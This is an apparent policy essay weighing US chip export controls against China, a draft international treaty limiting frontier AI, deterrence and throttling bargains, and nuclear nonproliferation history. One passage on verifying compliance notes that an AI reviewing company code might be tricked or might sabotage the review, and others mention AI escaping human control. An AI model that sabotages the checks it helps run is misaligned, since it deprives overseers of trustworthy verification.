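The draft also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, such as work on training a model across many small, scattered clusters. The authors are unhappy about this ban but think a limit on computing power would fail without it. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today with 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, a week's work on a cluster too small to need registering. A single discovery can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

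*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban. Monitoring known AI companies has good precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and a treaty body could station auditors inside AI companies in the same way. Other methods include automated review of a company's code, required statements of compliance signed by several employees from different divisions, and tests for gains in a model's ability that its declared training does not explain. Code review is reliable only if inspectors know they are seeing all the code and can trust the AI that reads it. Someone might trick that AI, or it might sabotage the review itself.

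Secret projects are harder to detect. To find them, Scher relies on intelligence agencies, interviews, searches and above all whistleblowers, perhaps with cash rewards and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Plausibly only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so it is practical to interview many of them. A right to search may be much less useful in practice than on paper, since no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state.

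Small experiments are probably the treaty's weakest point. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two well-known open-weight models, came from work that needed fewer than 8 H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Both numbers are below the treaty's limits for inspection, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, which offers some protection. A secret team would eventually need a large test to learn whether its ideas worked at scale, and large tests are easier to detect.

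Automation makes this worse. A government can watch a few thousand scientists, but anyone can copy an AI that does research, and a small enough one can run on consumer hardware. The 2025 draft assumed that existing models could not yet contribute much to building their successors, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about how people used finished models. That assumption is less plausible now. By September 2026 Amodei believed that recursive self-improvement was beginning, and a treaty signed now would also have to police the use of finished models, which the draft warned would be more intrusive and might become impossible.

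Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties would cut total frontier research effort to between 1 and 10% of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, a tenth of the effort would stretch those four years to about forty. Progress would probably fall by less, since the remaining researchers would choose the most promising ideas and could use AI to replace their missing colleagues. The ban therefore seems able to slow companies and lone academics considerably. I expect it would do much less to slow a competent government with a hidden data centre and a few hundred loyal scientists, which is the case each side will fear most.

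### Withholding AI from terrorists while great powers deter one another

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a plan that needs less agreement between the great powers. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They would deny dangerous AI to terrorists and rogue states by tracking advanced chips, stopping smugglers, guarding model weights against theft and building safeguards into the models. They compare this to controlling fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed to make a nuclear bomb.

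Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on deterrence between the United States and China. If either sought dominance through superintelligence, the other could sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by striking data centres. Knowing this, each should hold back. The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already exists to some degree. It adds a third element, national competitiveness, which includes making more chips at home.

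Deterrence of this kind requires each side to see what the other is doing and to find it threatening. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers the first condition likely to hold for China, because China has capable spies and American projects probably lack the security to keep them out. The second condition is less certain, because influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Beijing might watch an American project closely and still not think it worth stopping until very late.

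The part about terrorists has wider support. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which favours maximum pressure on Beijing, accepts that a biological weapon made with AI could be catastrophic for both countries, and that in the long run they will have to cooperate to prevent one. American controls alone cannot keep AI from terrorists, who can download Chinese open-weight models. A cut-off aimed at rogue actors therefore needs China's cooperation, and cutting China off gives it another reason to refuse.

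### Trading throttling for pacing

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in October 2026 that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They say Washington should therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" (slowing China's AI progress) to get a deal that binds both countries. By then, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development.

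Goldstein and Salib's earlier proposals were gentler. In March 2025, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* called international collaboration the rational response to China's advances. The following month, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* proposed that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI lab. Goldstein and Salib still want a shared outcome, but they now think a threat is needed to achieve it.

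Amodei also wants both pacing and export controls, but he would not relax the controls while the two countries talk. In a trade of throttling for pacing, the United States would use the controls to bargain. It would offer to slow its own developers and to refrain from throttling China's, and China would offer to slow its developers in return.

In a bargain of this type, the threat has to come first and be specific enough for China to know what will happen if it refuses. Both countries then have to start slowing together, or in small matching steps, because neither will go first on the other's promise. Washington has to lift restrictions as China complies, because otherwise China gains nothing by agreeing. It also has to be able to restore them, so that China loses something if it cheats.

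Some technologies suit this much better than others. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a buyer needs a steady supply, which the seller can stop. Rented computing power is better still, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer within hours. A chipmaking machine keeps producing for many years after delivery, and nobody can take back a published method or a downloaded model. An American government that wanted leverage would do better to rent out computing power than to sell chips, and much better to sell chips than the machines that make them. The present rules don't follow this order, since they allow some H200 sales but restrict renting abroad.

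The promise itself also poses a problem. If both countries slow down by the same proportion, the United States stays ahead and China gets the permanent second place that it supposedly will not accept. A common ceiling works better. The 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty is below what Chinese developers had already reached in 2025, so both sides' new models would face the same maximum. The United States would still own the strongest older models, many of them private. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests compensating a country in China's position with the previous generation of American models or a direct share of the economic gains.

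That suggestion comes from a scenario in which China puts pressure on the United States rather than the reverse. An American company builds an AI that can do almost all remote work, in a world where the United States has about 80% of the AI chips. China, afraid of what comes next, threatens war unless development slows, and the United States gives in. Most of the monitoring then falls on the United States because most of the chips are there. The scenario is fictional, but it illustrates a consequence that supporters of denial seldom mention, which is that the better a cut-off works, the more any later treaty will involve Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

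### Who is cut off, and until when

The proposals differ from one-sided denial less in their tools than in their targets and in what would bring the restrictions to an end.

| Proposal | Who loses access | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided denial (Amodei) | China and other autocracies | A few years | China learns to make enough chips of its own |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Any country that stays out | As long as superintelligence remains unsafe, perhaps decades | The country joins and accepts inspection |
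| Throttling for pacing (Goldstein and Salib) | China, if it refuses to slow down | Until there is a deal | Both countries accept limits |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Terrorists and rogue states | Indefinitely | No bargain, since the aim is to keep them out for good |

Only the middle two use denial to change a government's mind, so only they depend on that government believing its answer will make a difference.

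### Whether China would believe the offer

A little algebra shows what the threat needs. Let *H* be the harm that a cut-off would do to China, *C* the cost to China of limiting its own AI, and *B* the benefit it gets from limits on American AI. Let *q* be the chance, as Beijing sees it, that the United States imposes the cut-off if China refuses, and *p* the chance that it holds back or lifts the restrictions if China agrees. Refusing costs China *qH* on average. Agreeing costs (1 − *p*)*H* + *C* − *B*. China does better by agreeing if

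*C* < *B* + (*p* + *q* − 1)*H*.

The last term is the leverage. If Beijing is 90% sure that refusal brings the cut-off and 90% sure that agreement avoids it, the leverage is 80% of the harm. If it believes there is a 90% chance of a cut-off whatever it does, *p* falls to 10% and the leverage is zero, however harmful the cut-off would be. A permanent restriction may therefore slow China down, but it gives China no reason to agree to a treaty.

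The evidence on *H* is mixed. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that China did not want the chips that Trump had just offered. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave a more careful account, in which Beijing would make customers keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips supply whatever Chinese companies could not produce. A cut-off would then still hurt China, but less as Chinese production grows. A threat of throttling is therefore probably worth more now than it will be in five years.

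The H200 decision was a poor sign for both *p* and *q*. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that Trump had won a trade truce from Xi Jinping in October 2025 without offering any chips, then allowed the sales about six weeks later and apparently got nothing from China for them. The episode shows that Washington can relax a restriction, but it also gives a Chinese negotiator some reason to think that waiting works as well as conceding, which lowers *q*. In December 2026, Rhodium Group described American policy as between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and thought a middle path more likely than either. That makes for a weak threat, even if it may be workable as trade policy, because Beijing can't predict what it would lose by refusing or gain by agreeing.

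Making the controls negotiable weakens the cut-off before anyone has used it in a negotiation. Allies have less reason to give up Chinese business for a restriction that Washington may soon trade away, and companies have more reason to maintain ties with their Chinese customers.

Some people in Washington would never want to lift the cut-off. CFR estimates that China is only eight months behind and expects Chinese cyberattacks and military operations using AI to become perhaps the largest threat to the United States and its allies. National Institute for Public Policy (2026) opposes an agreement on principle, saying that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. If such views are influential, Beijing has good reason to doubt an American promise to lift the cut-off.

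Scher and colleagues can partly answer this, because their agreement assumes distrust and lets each country check the other with its own inspectors and spies. The Center for American Progress, writing about pacing, likewise holds that a deal requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. Relief under the draft also comes with supervision, so China would get its chips in registered buildings that American inspectors could enter. A hawk whose main fear is an uncontrolled Chinese superintelligence should prefer this to the present situation, in which China has fewer chips but nobody inspects them.

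The draft treaty will not satisfy hawks whose main fear is the Chinese army. It is aimed at superintelligence and leaves countries free to run existing models, and its limits on training would not stop them from using those models for military planning or hacking. For these hawks, no amount of inspection would make up for lifting the cut-off. The disagreement is over whether superintelligence or the Chinese army is the greater danger, and people who have called for export controls on both grounds would have to choose.

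Some who favour talks dislike the threat for the opposite reason. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) argues that safety discussions should be kept apart from the economic contest because existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China. Townhall's opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a similar suspicion at a meeting in Beijing. When the columnist mentioned that the Americans and Soviets had spent more than a decade working towards nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

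Throttling would deepen that suspicion, and Goldstein and Salib can answer it only by making the deal visibly fair, which is why they insist that it must not fix China in second place. The term *B* matters here. If Chinese leaders came to fear an American superintelligence, or losing control of one of their own, they would want limits on both countries for their own sake, and the threat could be mild. If they don't, the threat has to provide almost all of their reason to agree. I doubt that restricting chips could do that alone, given how quickly China is trying to make its own.

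Safety-minded people who want permanent restrictions may be conflating two goals. The first is that nobody should train dangerous models until researchers know how to control them, and a treaty could keep that restriction in force for decades. The second is that China in particular should have less computing power than America. Washington has to be willing to trade away only the second goal, and it could say so in advance.

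## The case for keeping trade and research exchange open

Critics of a cut-off would relax at least some restrictions now, without waiting for a treaty, but for very different reasons. Some think only cooperation can make AI safe. Others want China to keep buying American chips, and many of them doubt that AI could end in catastrophe. Supporters of open science think shared research produces more knowledge, including about safety. The Chinese government objects that America is trying to hold China down. These reasons are independent of each other, and they count against different parts of a cut-off.

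### Safety needs contact

An AI system that escaped control could do harm far from the country that built it, so safety rules that leave out either of the two leading countries may protect nobody. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, argued that American controls had blocked progress towards common rules. He wrote that no rules could be acceptable worldwide unless the Chinese government and Chinese companies helped make them. He noted that Amodei, now a leading advocate of controls, had warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

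Triolo also fears that the race could start a war. Many people in Washington believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as a person at most mental work, will be able to dominate the others. If both governments believe this and neither can see how close the other is, either might attack the other's data centres to be safe. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, where the foundry TSMC makes the most advanced American-designed chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on the threat of such sabotage to keep the peace, but Triolo thinks a misunderstanding could easily trigger an attack. He thinks regular talks would reduce the danger even if neither country agreed to slow down.

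Some Chinese researchers already discuss AI risk with foreign colleagues. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Chinese academics and safety researchers attended a meeting in Singapore on research priorities for AI safety, alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments' safety institutes, but no leading Chinese developer came. Triolo would invite Chinese companies into the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and ease controls on chips for inference (running finished models) to build confidence.

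Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society proposes several forms of cooperation in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. He wants hotlines that the American and Chinese governments will both answer, so that neither mistakes a terrorist's cyberattack for an attack by the other. Each country would warn the other of security holes it finds in the other's banks and power grids. They would also agree on a list of dangerous viruses and molecules, and synthesis machines, which come mostly from China or America, would be designed not to make anything on it. These steps require little trust, because both governments lose if terrorists succeed.

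Graylin calls it "complete BS" that China would race ahead if America slowed down. He says China already regulates AI more than America or Europe does, and its internet regulator has checked more than 700 models before release. This is useful evidence that Beijing will put limits on its AI companies, but weaker evidence that it will guard against loss of control, since the regulator checks for unwelcome political messages as well as for safety. Graylin considers a "terminator scenario" possible but less likely than misuse by hackers and terrorists, and his proposals mostly address misuse.

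This argument counts against export controls only if contact would substantially reduce the risk and the controls prevent that contact. The second condition looks doubtful. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser when the chip controls began, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that American and Chinese officials held a long meeting on AI risk in Geneva in 2024, and that Biden and Xi agreed in November of that year that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both happened after two rounds of chip controls. Supporters of denial can add that Washington and Moscow signed arms-control agreements during the Cold War while trading very little advanced technology.

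Those talks had modest results. The statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, and the Geneva meeting produced nothing significant. Triolo could reasonably say that less hostile relations would have produced more, but there is no way to test this. The case is probably stronger for contact between scientists than between presidents, who can always arrange a meeting. A visa refusal or the US government's blacklisting of an institute may prevent a researcher from attending a conference. The need for contact is therefore a good reason to protect talks and joint safety research, but a weak reason to sell chips.

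### Keeping China dependent on American chips

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wants to sell chips to China because the sales keep developers there dependent on Nvidia and pay for American research. Developers write software to suit particular chips, so a company that has built everything on Nvidia's products finds it expensive to switch. A ban could instead give Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, a protected home market, as Huang argued in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huawei could then use the profits to improve its chips and sell them around the world.

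Dependence also lets the seller threaten to cut off supply. Scharre (2023), in *To Stay Ahead on AI, the U.S. Needs to Work with China*, gives the example of Huawei's 5G business, which the United States crippled in 2020 by cutting off its supply of advanced chips. The United States could do this only because Huawei relied on chips made with American technology.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made a similar case inside the government. Triolo writes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (early 2026) that Sacks and Huang wanted to sell China less advanced chips to keep its developers "addicted" to American technology. They persuaded Trump to allow the H200 sales. But Huang said in his written testimony to a Senate committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other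 country.

Most people who make this argument doubt that AI poses an existential risk, as Huang's relaxed view of recursive self-improvement suggests. They want the United States to lead economically and technologically, so their argument needs further premises to apply to the risk of human extinction. Someone worried about a reckless Chinese AI project would have to believe that the United States would use its leverage in time to stop that project.

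Timing is a serious problem for a ban on chip sales because chips already sold keep working. Suppose China doubles its purchases every year and each chip lasts four years. A year after a ban, China would still have 93% of the chips it had when the ban began, and after two years it would have 80%. The ban would mainly prevent growth. After one year, China would have a little under half the chips it would have had with continued sales. If it already had enough for a dangerous training run when the ban began, the ban would come too late.

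Supporters of denial also answer that China decided to replace American chips long before America restricted them. Beijing set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls. But Graylin, who worked in China when the restrictions arrived, told Lindsay that every contact of his in the Chinese chip industry got a call from the government offering money and help finding customers. Officials then made data centres buy some domestic chips, which had been three to five years behind. One contact said that nobody used to buy from him. If Graylin's account is typical, China had the ambition and some of the money before the controls, but its chipmakers gained customers because of them.

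The H200 case is harder for Huang to explain, because selling American chips can't keep China dependent if it wants independence enough to turn them down. Graylin says that Beijing declined the H200, even though it was about twice as good as Huawei's chips, to leave a market for Chinese suppliers. Triolo says Beijing was also reluctant because it disliked the talk of addiction and was unlikely to let Chinese companies meet some of the American conditions, such as naming their customers. Some Chinese companies did want the chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper report, quotes an analyst as saying that companies had planned to run models on H200s and had to revise their plans when shipments stopped.

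Graylin also concludes from the refusal that China isn't racing to AGI. If Beijing believed that the first country to reach AGI would rule the world, it would have taken the better chips. This is a fair point against some American fears, but Beijing may have expected to catch up later with chips that nobody could take away.

Huang's argument also depends on how close Chinese chipmakers are to success. He said in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, then revised this to "nanoseconds behind". FDD (2026), testimony to a House committee from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, counters that China still cannot make advanced chips at scale. Selling preserves little dependence if China is about to match American chips anyway, while a ban would set it back a great deal if it is many years away. Selling makes most sense between these extremes,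 when Huawei's progress depends on whether Chinese customers can buy American chips instead.

A ban might strengthen Chinese chipmakers and still slow the most dangerous work. The analysts Tao interviewed expected both. They thought domestic chips could take over much of the work of running existing models, but the cost of large clusters would keep the best Chinese models behind the best American ones for "quite some time". Someone worried about a new, uncontrollable model would care more about holding back frontier training than about Huawei's market share.

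Nvidia has a lot of money at stake in this debate. In May 2026 its forecast counted no sales to China, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, so any sales there would add to what investors expected. Brown's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race* quotes a lawmaker who said of Huang that "if I'm looking for someone to give me objective advice" about selling to China, "he's not it".

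Supporters of chip sales also argue that selling to China gives American companies some insight into Chinese AI, but events in late 2026 made this less convincing. Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned in November after reports about his private life raised security concerns, and the board reinstated him a little over a week later (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). In December, members of Congress questioned him about chips that may have reached China through Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (CBS News, 2026) notes that he had earlier been certain nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips, but in nearly 12 hours of testimony he largely said that he did not know or recall. Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.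 If a company can't tell which country its chips are in, it will struggle to learn what its customers are training on them.

### Open science and safety knowledge

Supporters of open science argue that research advances faster when more people can check and build on it. Graylin estimates that two to three million people work on AI research worldwide, while a closed company has perhaps 2,000 to 5,000 researchers. Anyone can experiment with an open-weight model. People have published about 200,000 variants of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and some are small enough to run on a laptop.

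Safety research may benefit particularly from open models, because researchers need a model's weights to study what happens inside it, and API customers of closed models do not get them. Huang told the Senate that open models help researchers examine and improve AI, including its safety, though his company also gains when more people run models on its chips. In July 2026 he opposed possible sanctions that would have stopped American companies from using Chinese open models, as Liang (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban on Chinese open source AI*. Triolo would like the whole industry to release its weights eventually, partly to give governments less reason to fear a secret breakthrough.

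Openness speeds up capability research as well as safety research, so producing more safety knowledge is not enough. Suppose that a dangerous capability is 30 months away and that researchers need 40 months to learn how to control it. If openness makes both kinds of research 25% faster, the capability arrives in 24 months and the means of controlling it in 32. This shortens the dangerous gap from 10 months to 8 but doesn't close it. For safety to come first in this example, the speedup factor for safety research would have to be at least a third larger than the one for capability research. Nobody has shown that openness favors safety research this much, although it might, since companies already have strong reasons to pay for capability research.

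Supporters of denial reply that openness also arms the rival and everyone else. Freely available American model weights would make the distillation that Chhabra complained of easier, and terrorists could use them too. Graylin partly agrees. He says some dangerous tools are already public, such as AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and, with only 93 million parameters, runs on his laptop. He would therefore guard recipes for and data on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and he objects to American national laboratories sharing such data with private AI companies.

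The case for open science is weak against the chip controls, which do not restrict published research. DeepSeek published its best-known models while those controls were in force. The case is much stronger against full decoupling, which would restrict students, joint papers and access to models. A US order in June 2026 showed the harm on a small scale. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a possible security threat. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. A lasting rule of this kind could stop foreign safety researchers from studying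 their own company's models.

### China's objection to containment

The Chinese government regards the controls as an attempt to contain China. On 17 November 2026, its commerce ministry opposed the new American rule on remote access, saying the rule interfered in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and disrupted global chip supply chains. China's alternative is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. It says that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, supports a larger role for developing countries and the United Nations, and calls for AI to remain under human control.

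Beijing has some grounds for suspicion. China plans to bring AI into 90% of its economy by 2030, and Triolo thinks Chinese officials therefore see broad limits on AI chips as limits on economic growth. American politicians often encourage this view. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, on preserving American "dominance for generations to come", which is a clearly different aim from gaining a year or two for safety research.

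Some Chinese academics also doubt the safety case. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University asked why the ban should stop at the American border if the aim was humanity's long-term safety. This is their own criticism, not official policy, but Chinese officials could easily make the same point.

As with Anthropic's commercial interest, a suspect motive does not settle whether the controls reduce existential risk. The Chinese position would offer a safer alternative only if a body open to all states could bind the two that lead in AI. China would have to let foreigners inspect its data centres, as the draft treaty requires, and stop its own companies when they exceeded agreed limits. A declaration of equal rights to develop AI doesn't commit China to any of this. If anything, it conflicts with such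 commitments, since a limit on superintelligence would restrict every country's right to develop AI.

Supporters of denial also point out that China uses export controls itself. Since April 2025, it has required licences for exports of seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, and its draft list of October 2026 would restrict exports of AI technology. A senior Chinese trade official explained the rare earth controls by saying that "we cannot have rare earths coming back to us in missile guidance systems". An American official could justify chip controls in much the same way. Triolo sees a difference in scope, because China appears to be aiming at military users while American rules reach far into civilian industry, but this difference supports narrower controls rather than none.

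### Narrow controls with continued contact

Many people want to withhold some technology while keeping other links open. Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes on military AI, set out an early version of this position in April 2023. He would refuse to work with China's military or anyone involved in human rights abuses, but would sell to ordinary companies and welcome Chinese researchers. He wrote that over 90% of Chinese undergraduates who moved to the United States for a PhD stayed there afterwards, so America gained more from the exchange than China did. His reasons were competitive, and he did not discuss safety talks.

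Scharre also noticed that a fixed limit becomes stricter over time. Suppose the best permitted chip starts out half as powerful as the world's best chip, and the best chips double in power every two years. After four years, the permitted chip would be only an eighth as powerful as the best one. Triolo would let the limit rise with the industry. He suggests reserving the strictest controls for Nvidia's Rubin chips or a later generation, which would put the H200 well within what China could buy. He would also lift all controls on memory chips and add talks on AI governance, hoping that a narrower policy would make Beijing more willing to take part.

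A rising limit keeps China roughly the same distance behind, which may be enough for someone who cares about relative military power but is less reassuring to someone who fears AI itself. A model becomes dangerous at some level of capability, even if the leader's models are much stronger by then, and a rising limit only delays China from reaching that level. The narrow approach therefore depends on its talks producing safety measures before the delay runs out.

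Sullivan puts more weight on the talks. He wants sustained, senior meetings between the two governments on terrorism, accidents between AI-equipped armies, and misaligned AI that might threaten "grievous harm to humanity". He also wants America to compete hard to keep its lead. He expects progress to be slow, partly because officials cannot count algorithms the way they count missiles, and partly because private companies build most American AI and would have to take part. His own record somewhat supports the idea that controls and talks can coexist, though the talks achieved little in their first year or so.

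Sullivan and Triolo agree that the two governments should talk, but they disagree about which restrictions count as narrow. While in office, Sullivan promised a "small yard" of restricted technologies with a "high fence" around it. Triolo complains that the restrictions grew to cover whole supply chains, including factories making chips that nobody in the industry considered advanced. If the aim is to prevent the training of an uncontrollable model, the restrictions could concentrate on very large computing clusters, the chips that fill them and the machines that make those chips. Washington could leave most memory for phones and laptops, most foreign students and nearly all safety research unrestricted.

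## What nuclear and biological controls show

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He likened the argument that America wins if the world runs on American technology to boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. He had made the North Korea comparison at Davos earlier that month and called the chip sales "crazy", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

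North Korea is a difficult case for advocates of denying technology to rivals, because it acquired nuclear weapons although nobody sold it one. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (2016), James Acton recounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, found the country in breach of its obligations in 1994. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. It enriches uranium with machines derived from stolen European designs.

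Chips also differ from bombs because a single chip can do little harm, and because hospitals and weather forecasters use the same chips as AI developers. Fred Zhang wrote in *The China AI panic misses what history keeps teaching us* (Pearls and Irritations) that chips are closer to engines than to warheads. The difference helps Amodei's argument in one respect. Letting one bomb in twenty through would be a disaster, but a control that let through one chip in twenty might still keep a rival from training the largest models.

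Zhang also argues that excluding China from a technology tends to backfire. Europe pushed China out of its Galileo satellite navigation project, and China built its own system, BeiDou. The United States kept China off the International Space Station, and China built the Tiangong station. These cases are good evidence that China can eventually do without foreign partners, but they don't show that exclusion sped China up. China finished Tiangong in 2022, 11 years after Congress barred NASA from working with it, and Amodei hopes to gain only a few years. Zhang acknowledges that frontier AI may have tighter bottlenecks than satellites did.

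A fairer comparison is with the materials and machines needed to make a nuclear bomb. Hendrycks and his co-authors, for example, liken chips to fissile material. Governments have tried to withhold the inputs to weapons, an approach called supply-side control, since 1946. They have also tried it on pathogens, computers and software.

### The American atomic monopoly

The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* was close to a complete cut-off. It gave the government ownership of all fissionable material in the country. It also classed everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power as "restricted data", unless a new Atomic Energy Commission cleared it for publication. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it. The Act also banned exchanging information with other countries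 about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

The ban applied to Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. The UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), a history of Britain's decision to build an atomic bomb, describes how Prime Minister Clement Attlee pressed President Truman for cooperation and received reassurances but little help. American officials knew that Britain was the next most likely country to build a bomb, since its experienced scientists were coming home, and they saw no benefit to the United States in helping.

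On 8 January 1947, a small group of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb, although the government could not afford it. The ministers in charge of spending did not attend the meeting. Britain first tested a bomb in October 1952, according to a UK Government factsheet.

The cut-off gave Britain a reason to become self-sufficient, though it was not the only one. In November 1945, nine months before the Act, Winston Churchill told Parliament he assumed it was already agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody objected. It is similarly uncertain how much American controls contributed to China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips, since China had a national chip fund eight years before the controls began. In both cases the government already wanted independence, and the cut-off made it more urgent. Britain would presumably have built a bomb sooner and more cheaply with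 American help, but nobody can say how much sooner.

Secrecy was less effective against the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years after the Act and three years before Britain, the wartime ally that the Act had shut out. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the wartime British team, had been spying for Moscow, so the Soviets had the most valuable secrets before Congress passed the Act. A rival that stole a finished AI model would gain in the same way.

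Acton calls the American nuclear policy of 1946 to 1954 "develop and deny". President Eisenhower replaced it with "develop and disseminate", offering other countries nuclear technology on the condition that they used it peacefully. Acton's third strategy, "desist and discourage", means forgoing a technology and urging others to do the same. The United States has mostly taken this approach since 1976 to reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Amodei's proposal for chips is a form of develop and deny. The draft treaty against superintelligence would combine the other two strategies, since members would stop training dangerous models but could still buy chips under inspection.

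The United States also tried for a treaty in 1946. The Baruch Plan would have put the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under international control, but America would have kept its own bombs until the system was running. The plan drew on the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which argued that inspection alone could never make a ban on atomic weapons secure. The Soviet Union refused, seeing the plan as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance, according to a study that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises. Goldstein and Salib expect China to make a similar complaint about any deal that leaves it permanently second.

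The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) succeeded in 1968 partly because it offered countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from all parties to work towards disarmament. In return, those countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. An American official privately dismissed the disarmament promise as "an essentially hortatory statement". Countries without the bomb have resented the neglect of that promise ever since, and Acton says this resentment now obstructs attempts to tighten inspection.

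### The suppliers' club and the centrifuge

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 46 member governments by 2016. It publishes one list of nuclear items and another of equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses. Buyers without recognised nuclear arsenals must accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, and members promise restraint in selling the most sensitive facilities.

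The group's rules are not legally binding, and its record is uneven. It did not meet from 1978 until 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had bought centrifuge parts from Western companies. It later waived its inspection requirement for India at the urging of the United States. China agreed to supply reactors to Pakistan in violation of the rules. Members took more than seven years to agree on a proposal to tighten the rules on enrichment and reprocessing.

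Enrichment is the step the group most wants to control. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and a practical warhead needs uranium that is at least 80% uranium-235. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form so fast that the lighter uranium-235 separates from the rest. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant links many of them in a "cascade".

R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear scientist who had advised the US State Department, asked whether export controls could have stopped countries from building centrifuges. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) combines the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries with once-secret American and British government studies and an examination of what the machine itself requires. According to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with Kemp, his team studied 21 programmes and spoke to technical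 directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

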